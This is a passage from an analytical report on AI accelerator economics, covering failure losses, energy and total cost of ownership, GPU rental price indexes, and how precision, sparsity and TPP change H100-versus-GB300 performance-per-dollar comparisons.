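A chip can be assigned to a job and still produce nothing useful. When one GPU fails in a large training run, the whole run usually stops and restarts from its last checkpoint, or saved copy. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, give a formula for the loss when the job has to wait for a repair:

GPU-hours lost per failure = (time to notice + half the checkpoint interval + restart time + repair time) × GPUs in the job

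A failure comes, on average, midway between two checkpoints, so the job loses half a checkpoint interval of work. Suppose a job on 4,096 GPUs fails ten times a month. The operator takes 10 minutes to notice each failure, saves a checkpoint every hour and needs 15 minutes to restart. The job then loses an average of 55 minutes per failure, which adds up to 1.3% of the month. If the job also has to wait four hours for each repair, the loss rises to 6.8%. Operators can avoid most of that wait by keeping spare servers ready.

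Nanos and colleagues wrote for customers who rent clusters, so they also count storage fees, support contracts and the time engineers spend on setup and debugging. In one scenario in SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, failures and idle spares waste 13.5% of a cluster's capacity at a top-rated provider and 28% at a lower-rated one. If both charged the same hourly price, a useful hour would cost 21% more from the lower-rated provider.

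These comparisons need some caution. The neocloud Nebius discloses in *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* that it commissioned SemiAnalysis to model three workloads, and Nebius came out cheapest in all three. Nanos and colleagues analyze the same kinds of workload. The method is sound, but a buyer should enter failure rates from a trial or a contract rather than accept the defaults.

### The share of energy, and what happens when power is scarce

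In the worked example, electricity is 8% of the H100's TCO and 6% of the GB300's. Colocation and electricity together are 26% and 20%. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) say in *InferenceMAX™*, which introduced SemiAnalysis' inference benchmark, that the two together are typically less than 20%. They assume a four-year life, which raises the capital charge and would lower the example's shares to 23% and 18%. Their figure therefore fits the GB300 but is a little low for an H100 at today's lower prices.

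Chen and colleagues conclude that a chip that produces 20% fewer tokens per megawatt is less than 4% worse in TCO, because power makes up less than 20% of TCO. The limit should be 5%, since producing the same number of tokens would take 25% more power. Either way, an operator that can get as much power as it wants has little reason to pay a large premium for a more efficient chip.

TCO understates the loss from using the less efficient chip when an operator can't get more power. Suppose a site has a fixed power supply and sells its output for twice what it costs to produce. With the less efficient chip, output and revenue fall by 20%, the cost per token rises by 5%, and profit falls by 24%. TCO understates this loss because it is calculated with the market price of power, while an operator that has run out would pay much more.

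Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a 100-megawatt US data center filled with GB200s. They estimate that opening a year late reduces the site's lifetime value by $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million. They assume that a GPU initially earns $10 an hour, twice SemiAnalysis' retail rate for the newer GB300, so they may well overstate the cost of delay. But the figure would have to be much lower for electricity prices to be the main concern of a company that has ordered chips and has no powered site for them.

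For such a company, performance per megawatt is the better measure. The GB300 uses 1.55 times as much power as the H100 but provides 2.4 times as much TPP per megawatt, compared with 1.9 times as much per dollar of TCO. The advantage over the H100 can be larger on real workloads. Chen and colleagues estimated that the B200, another Blackwell chip, produced about three times as many tokens per megawatt as the H100 on one open model, and seven times as many when each user received output faster.

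Those estimates rely on rated power, the most that each component should draw, and chips often draw less. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured power during large matrix multiplications. Intel's Gaudi 2, rated at 600 watts, drew 460 watts at 94% of its peak speed. An H100, rated at 700 watts, drew 690 watts at 59% of its peak speed. Rated power would overstate the Gaudi 2's consumption by 30% and the H100's by about 1%, a difference large enough to distort a ranking of the two.

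### How published models differ

Kim and colleagues also built a TCO model that needs only ratios, not actual prices. It compares system A with system B, assuming that each server needs the same infrastructure:

TCO of A relative to B = (*s* × price ratio + 1 − *s*) ÷ throughput ratio

Here *s* is the share of B's TCO spent on servers; the rest is infrastructure and electricity. Kim and colleagues set *s* to 50% for simplicity. A server with half B's price and half its throughput then costs 1.5 times as much for the same work. With *s* at 80%, which is closer to the GB300 example, it costs only 1.2 times as much. An even split therefore overstates the relative cost of cheap, slow chips at current prices.

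Other academic models leave out more. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that a GPU priced at 120,000 yuan costs $0.78 an hour, counting depreciation over three years, electricity, and maintenance at 3% a year. It assumes 100% use, which it acknowledges is an idealization, and leaves out the cost of capital. With an 8% cost of capital and 70% use, the estimate would rise to about $1.27, still without a host server or network. *Wattlytics* (2026), a planning tool for scientific clusters, models power in more detail. It relates a GPU's power use to its clock speed, so an operator can see whether running chips more slowly would save money.

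Data Gravity estimates that a GB300 costs $2.88 per used hour at 80% use. It spreads $5.68 million per deployed rack evenly over five years and adds $318,000 a year for colocation. Including an 8% cost of capital would raise the figure to $3.45. Morgan Stanley's model of a 100-megawatt site, as Wccftech describes it, spreads $660 million of infrastructure costs over ten years. Per megawatt, that is little more than half of CRA's figure. Using CRA's figure would add $54 million a year, which is small compared with the bank's GPU costs of up to $2.27 billion over four years, or $568 million a year.

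| Model | What it covers | What it omits or simplifies |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Servers, network, colocation, electricity, cost of capital | Publishes hourly totals without a breakdown |
| Epoch AI | Servers, network, building, substations, land, staff, taxes, water, cost of capital | No on-site power plant; gives cost per year, not per used hour |
| Data Gravity | Deployed rack, colocation | Cost of capital, storage, core network switches |
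| *Who Pays for Thinking?* | Servers, network, storage, hosting, operations, cost of capital | Charges for electricity separately |
| *Beyond Benchmarks* | GPU, electricity, cooling, maintenance | Host server, network, cost of capital, idle time |
| Kim and colleagues | Servers, infrastructure, electricity | Ratios only; splits cost evenly between servers and infrastructure |

Estimates also use different units. Epoch AI's estimate of the annual cost per megawatt fell from $10.8 million to $8.5 million when it updated an earlier model and replaced H100s with GB200s. This doesn't show that a GB200 is cheaper to own than an H100, because each GB200 uses more power, so fewer fit in a megawatt. Epoch AI also changed the size of the site and some prices.

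### Common errors

The worst mistake is to compare one chip's TCO with another's purchase price. An H100 bought for $26,000 and used constantly for five years has a purchase cost of $0.59 an hour. The GB300's TCO of $2.73 an hour is 4.6 times that figure, but only about twice the H100's TCO.

Analysts can also count the network twice. A server's price already includes its network cards, and a GB300 rack's price includes the switches that link its 72 GPUs, so only the equipment outside the server or rack needs adding. Patel and Nishball's 2024 estimates for an H100 cluster, $283,000 to $318,000 per server, include the whole network but no storage. An analyst who mistook the lower figure for the price of a server alone and added 18% for network and storage would add about $51,000, much of it for equipment already in the price.

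Electricity can also be counted twice. SemiAnalysis' power figures include cooling, so multiplying them by the PUE would wrongly add 14%. Cloud prices also include electricity. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the economic value of AI systems' work with the energy they use, prices computing at cloud rates and rightly adds no separate charge for power.

Assuming full use makes the GB300 appear to cost $2.73 per used hour instead of $3.41. If an analyst makes this assumption for both chips, the ratio between their costs stays the same. But it makes owning look cheaper relative to renting than it is, because an owner pays for idle hours while a customer who rents by the hour can stop paying.

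## Using cloud rental prices

The hourly price of renting an accelerator covers the chip, its server, the network, electricity and data center space, all of which an owner buys separately. It also includes the provider's profit and some compensation for the risk that the chip will sit idle or lose value early. SemiAnalysis puts the retail price of an H100 at $1.78 an hour, 23 cents more than a neocloud's hourly cost of owning one. "Retail" probably means a three-year contract with 25% paid upfront, which is how Chen and colleagues defined SemiAnalysis' rental rate in October 2025.

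A rental price shows what customers will pay to use a chip now, whereas a purchase price depends on what the buyer expects the chip to earn over several years, and those expectations can be wrong. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents rose from late 2025, although most of the industry had expected them to drop considerably as cheaper computing from Blackwell chips became available. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same price they had agreed two or three years earlier.

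Analysts can also use rental prices to test an assumption about service life. In the ownership example, running an H100 costs about $0.49 an hour for space, electricity, staff and repairs. In March 2026, H100s rented for about $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract, nearly five times as much, so an owner with enough power had good reason to keep an H100 running.

### On-demand, spot and reserved contracts

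An on-demand customer can start and stop at any time, so the provider bears the cost of idle hours. Spot capacity usually costs less because the provider can take it back at short notice. A reserved contract commits the customer for a fixed period, from a day to several years. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells reservations called Capacity Blocks, which last from one day to several weeks and which customers pay for up front (ITPro, *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*).

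Most of the rental market consists of contracts of six months or more, according to SemiAnalysis. AI labs dominate the four- and five-year deals, which can cover tens of thousands of GPUs. Long contracts make it easier for a neocloud to borrow, since its lenders can see where the money will come from. These contracts often require a prepayment of about 25%. At an 8% cost of capital, prepaying a quarter of a three-year contract adds about 3% to its effective cost compared with paying monthly.

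A reserved hour costs the same whether or not the customer uses it. Reserving therefore saves money only if the share of hours used is higher than the reserved price divided by the on-demand price. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median posted prices for an H100 in November 2026 of $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved, so the break-even point is 83%. For Nvidia's B300, at $9.32 and $5.02, it is 54%.

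Spot prices have to be divided by the share of hours that produce useful work. If interruptions waste 20% of the time, a spot price of $2.46 an hour becomes $3.08 per useful hour. Spot capacity can also become expensive when chips are scarce. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay AWS $14 an hour for a B200 on spot terms.

### How far quotes for one chip differ

In late 2026, the highest posted rental price for an H100 was more than five times the lowest. The table combines figures from Sarı, Together AI's *NVIDIA H100* and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Oracle's price comes from Keenable's *The cheapest H100s rent for $1.60–$1.79 an hour* (2026), and CoreWeave's prices are one-eighth of the server prices in Keenable's *There is no single H100 price* (2026).

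| H100 offer | Date in 2026 | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lium, on-demand | November | $1.79 |
| CoreWeave, spot | August | $2.46 |
| Together AI, reserved for 31–90 days | October | $3.45 |
| Together AI, on-demand | October | $3.99 |
| AWS, Capacity Block | October | $5.97 |
| CoreWeave, on-demand | August | $6.16 |
| Oracle, list price | August | $10.00 |

Oracle and AWS are large general-purpose clouds, and the others specialize in GPUs. Large clouds tend to charge more, though CoreWeave's on-demand price is higher than AWS's reserved price. The products also differ, since some quotes cover a single GPU and others a server of eight, with different processors, memory and networking. Together AI charges $5.49 for an H100 that comes with its service for running models, 38% more than for one in an ordinary cluster. Hourly prices also exclude the fees many clouds charge for moving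 data out.

### How indexes and surveys are compiled

Many rental indexes start from posted prices because these prices are easy to collect. Sarı records posted prices weekly for 17 GPU models, calculates a monthly median for each provider and then takes the median across providers. The index excludes negotiated contracts, so it misses most large deals.

Changes in the sample can also look like changes in price. Sarı's median for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but much of the increase comes from adding expensive new chips. The November figure is halfway between the prices of AMD's MI300X ($2.92) and Nvidia's B200 ($7.99), and the group also includes the B300, which wasn't on the market in October 2024.

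On-demand providers tend to hold their posted prices flat while the share of chips in use rises and falls, and then change them suddenly. In June 2025, AWS cut its on-demand H100 prices by up to 45% (*Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances*, 2025), which increased the computing that a dollar bought there by as much as 82%. The share of chips in use is a better sign of demand than the price, but few providers publish it.

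Transaction indexes record what customers paid. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares one such index with the median advertised price in the same week of October, which was 29% higher at $3.53. Discounts can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, because the transaction index covers only neoclouds and gives more weight to larger rentals, while the advertised median comes from 36 on-demand listings.

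Surveys can capture prices in private contracts, which listings miss. Each month, SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers about prices for one-year H100 contracts and publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against transactions, including a few that it arranges itself. Outsiders can't check the responses, however, and the free version covers only one chip and one contract length.

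SemiAnalysis also publishes an index that blends survey data with prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces. The index gives large clouds more weight and rejects implausible jumps, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite price of an H100 stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from November 2025 to March 2026, while the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts rose 36%. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, so new customers couldn't rent at some of the quoted prices.

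Two indexes can also show nearly the same price at the end of a period after differing widely during it. The *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to one company's indexes, describes two H100 series that ended May 2026 at $2.64 and $2.63. One rose gradually, while the other jumped to about $3.20 and fell back. A trend measured from or to that peak would be off by about 20%.

### Why a trend in rents can mislead

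A series of rental prices for a chip shows only the combined effect of several factors. The price falls when newer chips do the same work more cheaply, which is a sign of technical progress. It also falls as the server wears, since an older server is more likely to fail and has fewer years left. It rises when accelerators are in short supply.

SemiAnalysis' figures for H100 rental prices on one-year contracts include a long fall and a sharp rise. The table uses the midpoint of each price range and treats the H100's performance as constant, so performance per dollar changes only when the rental price does.

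| Period | Rent per hour | Yearly change in computing per dollar | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 to October 2025 | $2.98 to $1.70 | +32% | 2.5 years |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 | −54% | Halves every 11 months |
| Whole period | $2.98 to $2.35 | +10% | About 7 years |

Rahman compared different chips, while this series follows a single chip that never got faster. Its 32% growth up to October 2025 therefore measures something different from Rahman's 30% trend for hardware, though the similar figures make it look believable. For the same chip over the same two years, SemiAnalysis' composite index gives 53% annual growth, a doubling time of 1.6 years.

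SemiAnalysis attributes the rise that followed to growing demand from AI agents and image and video generation, and to a jump in memory prices. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud operators delayed or canceled new clusters, which made the shortage worse. The rise had little to do with chip technology.

Scarcity also affects comparisons between chips, because it doesn't raise all rents equally. Tunguz (2026) reports that the B200's price on one index rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks, and that its premium over the H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80. If the premium figures cover the same weeks, the B200's rent rose from 1.1 to 1.6 times the H200's. Its advantage in TPP per dollar would then have fallen from 2.0 times to 1.4 times without any change in either chip. The index comes from Ornn, which also produced the H100 series with the $3.20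 peak, so Ornn's method may explain part of the jump.

Comparing the rents of old and new chips in the same month removes the effect of changes over time, but rents adjust to make old and new chips similarly good value. If an old chip offered much less computing per dollar, customers would leave it until its owner cut the rent. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up AWS “Blackwell” GPU Systems Against Prior GPUs And Trainiums* shows this in AWS prices from July 2025. Ninety days of FP16 performance cost $10.21 per teraFLOP/s on the smaller-memory version of the A100, $9.88 on the H100 and $9.14 on the GB200. The GB200 offered only 12% more performance per dollar than the A100, a chip from 2020. A trend through those prices would show price-performance growing by less than 3% a year and badly understate how much the hardware had improved.

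### When to use rental prices

Rental prices suit customers who will never buy a chip, since they show what those customers would pay. They are also useful for chips that companies mostly rent out, such as Google's TPUs. Google only began to record revenue from selling TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes. A TPU's rental price includes Google's markup, unlike its procurement cost. AWS offers both its Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs through Capacity Blocks, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML*. A customer can therefore compare the two under one type of contract. But AWS could charge little for Trainium to attract customers, so a low rental price doesn't prove that the chip is cheap to make.

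Rents are a poor basis for long trends. SemiAnalysis' H100 series starts in 2023 and Sarı's data in July 2024. Sarı notes that GPUs from before 2020 are still available, but mostly from small specialist clouds. Joining these clouds' current rents to large clouds' old list prices would mix a change of seller with a change in technology. Release prices have gaps but are better for a ten-year trend.

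### The rental price of a GB300 relative to an H100

Providers rarely publish a rental price for the GB300. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, found in August 2026 that the GB200 had a published hourly rate but the GB300 didn't. The B300's rental price is a reasonable substitute. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* puts the B300's ownership cost in July 2026 at $2.26 an hour, 2% below the GB300's. However, customers may pay more to rent the GB300 because its rack of 72 linked GPUs suits large models.

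The AWS prices are the best matched on date and contract. AWS raised Capacity Block prices by about 20% in July 2026, bringing the B300 to $14.04 an hour, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). The Miami Herald reports $5.97 for the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. By October, AWS was also charging $5.97 for the H100. The table also includes Sarı's medians and SemiAnalysis' retail rates. Throughout, it uses the GB300's TPP, which is 3.8 times the H100's.

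| Basis of comparison | H100 or H200 | B300 or GB300 | Rent ratio | GB300's TPP per dollar relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Capacity Blocks, July 2026 | $5.97 | $14.04 | 2.4 | 1.6× |
| Median on-demand price, November 2026 | $3.92 | $9.32 | 2.4 | 1.6× |
| Median reserved price, November 2026 | $3.26 | $5.02 | 1.5 | 2.5× |
| SemiAnalysis' retail rates | $1.78 | $5.00 | 2.8 | 1.4× |

Both short-term comparisons give a rent ratio of about 2.4. The evidence for longer contracts is weaker. Sarı's reserved medians combine different contract lengths and come from different providers for each chip. SemiAnalysis' retail rates may date from different months, and its $1.78 for the H100 looks low compared with the $2.10 to $2.70 it reported for one-year contracts in April. Sarı and SemiAnalysis give nearly the same price for the newer chip, so almost all of the difference between them is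 in the H100 price.

A dollar of short-term rent buys about 1.6 times as much TPP on a GB300 as on an H100, compared with 1.9 to 2.7 times for a dollar of purchase price and 1.9 times for a dollar of TCO. The GB300's advantage is smaller for rental because providers charge a higher markup on the newer chip. The B300's median on-demand price is 4.1 times a large cloud provider's cost of owning it, compared with 3.4 times for the H100. Some of that markup probably reflects scarcity, and some may reflect memory and 4-bit performance, which customers value but TPP doesn't measure.

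A customer choosing between the two chips for a short job should use the 1.6 or, better, a quote for each. To measure progress between generations, comparing prices from when the chips were a similar age makes more sense. One-year H100 contracts cost about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023, and SemiAnalysis' retail rate for the GB300 is $5.00, or 1.6 times as much. At those prices, a dollar buys 2.3 times as much TPP on the GB300, before adjusting for inflation. The comparison slightly favors the GB300 if its rate is for a three-year contract, since longer commitments usually cost less per hour.

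## Choosing a peak figure: precision and sparsity

The comparisons so far have used total processing performance (TPP), by which the GB300 has 3.8 times the H100's performance. The same data sheets also support other ratios. The GB300 is 2.5 times as fast in dense FP16, and 7.6 times as fast if each chip uses the lowest precision it supports. Comparing the largest number on the GB300's data sheet with the H100's dense FP16 figure gives a ratio of 20.

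### How manufacturers calculate a peak

A peak comes from multiplication rather than measurement:

peak FLOP/s = processing units × multiply-and-add steps per unit per cycle × 2 × clock speed

The 2 appears because each step counts as two operations. Nvidia groups a GPU's arithmetic circuits into units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, give the inputs for Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. It has 224 SMs, each of which completes 32,768 FP4 steps per cycle at 2.38 GHz, for a total of about 35,000 teraFLOP/s. The GB200 has 160 SMs that do half as much per cycle at 1.90 GHz, which gives 10,000. Rubin's 3.5-fold gain therefore combines 1.4 times as many SMs, twice the work per SM and a clock 1.25 times as fast. (The clock speed in these sums is the "boost" speed, which a busy chip can't always hold.)

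Halving the number of bits in each number usually doubles the operations a chip can do per cycle. The same wiring can deliver twice as many numbers to the arithmetic units if each is half as long, and a multiplier for shorter numbers takes up less silicon. Manufacturers often include this doubling when they compare generations of chips. Nvidia (2022) said that the H100 had about six times the peak throughput of its predecessor, the A100. It attributed the gain to 22% more streaming multiprocessors (SMs), twice the speed per SM, a clock about 1.3 times as fast, and a doubling from using FP8 instead of FP16. A customer who stayed with FP16 got only the first three gains, which together give 3.2 times the A100's peak throughput.

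The table gives each GPU's peak in teraFLOP/s. The figures come from Nvidia's H100 and GB300 pages. The GB300 page gives totals for a rack of 72 GPUs.

| Format | H100, dense | H100, sparse | GB300, dense | GB300, sparse | GB300 ÷ H100, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | – | 83 | – | 1.2 |
| TF32 | 495 | 989 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| FP16 | 989 | 1,979 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
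| FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| FP4 | – | – | 15,000 | 20,000 | – |

The doubling is a design choice, and Nvidia no longer follows it. The GB300's dense FP4 rate is three times its FP8 rate. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) report in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that Nvidia made room by replacing many of the units for FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists use for simulations. The GB300's FP64 peak is only about 2% of the H100's. Nvidia also cut most of the chip's speed on 8-bit integers, which the GB300 processes at one-thirtieth of its FP8 rate, although both formats use eight bits.

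Rubin departs from the pattern at a different point, between FP16 and FP8. Nvidia's Rubin page lists a dense peak of 4,000 teraFLOP/s in FP16 and 17,500 in FP8, which is 4.4 times as high. Del Sozzo and colleagues left FP8 and FP4 out of their trends because these rates usually move in proportion to FP16, though they noted the B300 as an exception. Rubin is the second exception in a row, so an analyst should look up the peak for each format rather than extrapolate from FP16.

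GPUs with similar names can also have different peaks. Nvidia's page for its eight-GPU boards implies that each B300 has a peak of 13,500 teraFLOP/s in dense FP4, 10% less than the GPU in a GB300.

### Ordinary cores, tensor cores and TF32

The H100's data sheet lists 67 teraFLOP/s for FP32 and 989 for TF32. The FP32 figure is for the chip's 16,896 ordinary cores, each of which completes one multiply-and-add per cycle. The TF32 figure is for its 528 tensor cores, which only do matrix arithmetic, and it assumes sparsity. The dense TF32 figure is 495, still more than seven times the FP32 figure.

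TF32 covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32 but keeps 10 bits of each number's fraction instead of 23, so the tensor cores multiply 19-bit numbers despite the format's name. A trend that switches from FP32 on ordinary cores to TF32 on tensor cores therefore includes a drop in precision. On the A100, the first chip with TF32, that switch raises the peak from 19.5 to 156 teraFLOP/s.

Del Sozzo and colleagues treat the two formats as one because they want the best rate available for 32-bit work. They criticize studies that ignore tensor cores, and for AI they are right. The GB300 is only 1.2 times as fast as the H100 by the ordinary FP32 figure, so a dollar would buy about a quarter less computing on the newer chip at Epoch AI's prices, but almost nobody buys a GB300 for that kind of arithmetic. An analyst should use the tensor-core rate for AI and the ordinary rate for general computing,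 and shouldn't add them together, because a GPU can't reach both peaks at once.

### Structured sparsity

The sparse figures in the table assume that at least two of every four consecutive values are zero. Suppose a model has to multiply four weights by four inputs and add the results:

- weights: 0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7
- inputs: 2, 3, 4, 1
- exact result: 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 1.0

To use structured sparsity, a developer sets the two weights closest to zero to exactly zero. The chip then stores only 0.9 and −0.7, with a note of their positions, and multiplies them by the matching inputs. It does two multiplications instead of four and gets 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1. The sparse peak on the data sheet still includes all four multiplications, even though the chip skips half of them, so the headline rate doubles.

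In this example the shortcut changes the answer by 10%. Developers can retrain a model to recover some of the lost accuracy, but if three of the four weights matter, the pattern still requires removing one of them.

Patel and colleagues say that no one uses sparsity, and Chu and colleagues say that adoption was minimal, especially at low precision, where accuracy suffered most. Both claims are judgements by SemiAnalysis writers rather than survey results, but chip designers have acted as if they agree. Nvidia raised dense FP4 throughput by 50% on the GB300 and left sparse throughput unchanged, so sparsity can now speed up FP4 by a third at most. AMD's MI355X no longer supports sparsity in its 4-, 6- and 8-bit "MX" formats, which saved chip area.

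Nvidia is trying again with Rubin, which applies sparsity automatically while a model runs. Rubin's dense FP4 peak is 35,000 teraFLOP/s, and Nvidia advertises 50,000 for inference. How close a model gets to the higher figure depends on its data. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's claims that most models need no changes and that accuracy stays close to the dense result. Nvidia's evidence included a pair of images, which the reporter called a single handpicked example. Chu and colleagues write that many engineers remain skeptical. The dense figure of 35,000 is safer to use until independent tests show otherwise.

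Labels are a common source of error. Nvidia's H100 page marks the tensor-core figures with an asterisk. *H100*, a University of Tübingen guide for users of its computing cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the dense values are half as large. Nvidia's page for the DGX GB300, a complete rack system, labels its FP8 figure of 720,000 teraFLOP/s "without sparsity." This appears to be a mistake, because Nvidia's technical description of the chip gives a dense FP8 rate of 5,000 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 360,000 for the rack. An analyst who trusted the label would overestimate the rack's dense FP8 performance by a factor of two.

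Even specialists can get this wrong before a product ships. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues described Rubin's 50,000 teraFLOP/s as dense.

### A thousandfold gain in eight years

In 2024, Nvidia's Jensen Huang presented a slide showing a 1,000-fold rise in GPU performance over eight years. Such claims are often called Huang's law. The slide went from the P100, at 19 teraFLOP/s in FP16, to a Blackwell GPU, at 20,000 teraFLOP/s in FP4, a ratio of 1,053.

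The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) divided the gain by 4 to adjust for the change from 16 bits to 4, which left 263, but it kept the sparse figure for Blackwell. Nvidia's GB200 page lists 40,000 teraFLOP/s of sparse FP4 and 20,000 of dense FP4 for a module with two GPUs, so the dense rate per GPU is 10,000, half the sparse rate. Dividing the gain by 2 to correct for this leaves 132. Comparing dense FP16 rates directly gives the same result (2,500 ÷ 19).

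The P100 was a single die, while a Blackwell GPU joins two in one package. Per die, the gain is 66.

The Next Platform also gives a launch price of around $5,000 for the P100 and an expected launch price of $35,000 to $40,000 for the Blackwell chip, about 7.5 times as much.

| What the comparison counts | Gain in performance | Doubling time (years) | Gain per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
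| Nvidia's figures | 1,053× | 0.8 | 140× | 1.1 |
| Same precision | 263× | 1.0 | 35× | 1.6 |
| Same precision, no sparsity | 132× | 1.1 | 18× | 1.9 |
| Same precision, no sparsity, per die | 66× | 1.3 | 18× | 1.9 |

Counting by die doesn't change the gain per dollar, because it halves both the performance and the price. The remaining growth is still about 43% a year, close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41% for FP16. Much of it came from tensor cores, which the P100 lacked, and another gain of that kind would need an equally good new idea for specialized hardware.

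An analyst can use either the die or the package as the unit, but has to use the same one for price and performance. Nvidia's inconsistent naming makes this harder. In 2025 Nvidia counted each Rubin die as a GPU and named its new rack the NVL144, although the rack held 72 packages. It returned to the name NVL72 that December.

Most of the GB300's gain in dense FP16 throughput over the H100 comes from having two dies instead of one. Each die has only 1.26 times the throughput of the H100's single die. The whole package has 2.5 times the H100's throughput but 2.6 times as many transistors, so throughput per transistor did not improve. Buyers still get more throughput per dollar, because the package costs less than twice as much as an H100.

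### Total processing performance

US officials defined TPP, the product of speed and bit width, in the export rules of October 2023. The calculation uses dense operations per second, in trillions, and keeps the highest result across formats:

| Chip | FP16 × 16 | FP8 × 8 | FP4 × 4 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | – | 15,800 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
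| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

TPP suits an export rule, since a designer can't get below a limit just by quoting the chip's speed in another format. As a measure of progress, it relies on a 4-bit operation being worth a quarter of a 16-bit one. The GB200's hardware matches that ratio, since it can do four FP4 operations in the time of one FP16 operation. The GB300 can do six, and Rubin almost nine. TPP still counts each 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so a designer can now raise a chip's score by giving more of its silicon to low precision.

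The GB300's 3.8-fold advantage over the H100 in TPP therefore exists only in FP4. In any other tensor-core format listed for both chips, the advantage is 2.5-fold. FP4 also affects comparisons over longer periods. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 at 5.5 times the price in 2025 dollars, or 37 times as much performance per dollar. That calculation uses TPP, and without the GB300's extra FP4 units, the gain per dollar would be about 25-fold.

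### Whether lower precision counts as progress

The argument for counting low-precision operations at full value is that customers want a model's output and don't care how many bits the chip used. If a model gives equally good answers in FP4 and FP16, an FP4 operation is worth as much as an FP16 one, and TPP's weight of a quarter is too low. Epoch AI notes that AI developers have been moving to lower-precision formats as manufacturers optimize hardware for them.

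FP8 training is well established. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in FP8 in 2024, and the H100 was built for this kind of work, with software that sets each layer of a model to FP8 or 16-bit arithmetic. "FP8 training" therefore usually mixes the two, and the data sheet's FP8 peak applies only to the operations done in FP8.

FP4 is more common for serving finished models. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format. Nvidia says that its format, NVFP4, usually comes within about 1% of FP8's accuracy. That is a vendor's figure, but the design makes it plausible. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so NVFP4 gives every block of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scaling factor. This adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 uses about 3.5 times less memory than FP16, rather than 4 times less.

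There is less evidence for training in FP4. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, keeping some layers at higher precision. Their results were close to those of an FP8 run. Nvidia advertises the GB300's FP4 rate for inference and its FP8 rate for training, according to Lockwood, who publishes reference notes on computing hardware. With Rubin, Nvidia has begun to label the dense FP4 figure "training."

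Del Sozzo and colleagues argue against counting lower precision because an operation on shorter numbers does less and the formats can't keep shrinking. The second reason is stronger. Nvidia's slide covered two halvings, from 16 bits to 4, and two more would leave a single bit. A factor of 4 over eight years adds about 19% a year to a growth rate. A forecaster who extrapolates that growth assumes that developers will soon train and run models on 1-bit numbers.

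Lower precision also speeds up only part of the work. When a language model relates each token to earlier ones, a step called attention, the chip alternates between matrix multiplication and a function called softmax, which the tensor cores can't calculate. Patel and colleagues report that on the H100's generation, softmax takes half as long as the multiplication when the multiplication uses a 16-bit format, and just as long when it uses FP8. If the chip does one after the other, moving to FP8 cuts the total time by a third, a speedup of 1.5, although the peak on the data sheet doubles. Programmers can recover some of the difference by running the two at once, and Nvidia doubled the speed of the circuits used for softmax in the GB300.

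Lower precision is progress for anyone whose models can use it, but it doesn't help a scientist who needs FP64. An analyst should count the gain for a named workload when there is evidence that the workload stays accurate enough at the lower precision. For a long-run trend, it's better to report growth at a fixed precision and state the gain from smaller formats separately, because formats can't keep shrinking indefinitely.

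### The GB300 and the H100 on four measures

At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, a GB300 costs about 1.63 times as much as an H100. Holding that ratio fixed shows how much their relative price-performance depends on the choice of performance figure. All rates except TPP are in teraFLOP/s.

| Performance figure | H100 | GB300 | Performance ratio | Computing per dollar, GB300 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
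| Dense FP16 | 989 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 1.6× |
| TPP | 15,800 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 2.3× |
| Largest sparse figure | 3,958 (FP8) | 20,000 (FP4) | 5.1 | 3.1× |
| Lowest dense precision | 1,979 (FP8) | 15,000 (FP4) | 7.6 | 4.7× |

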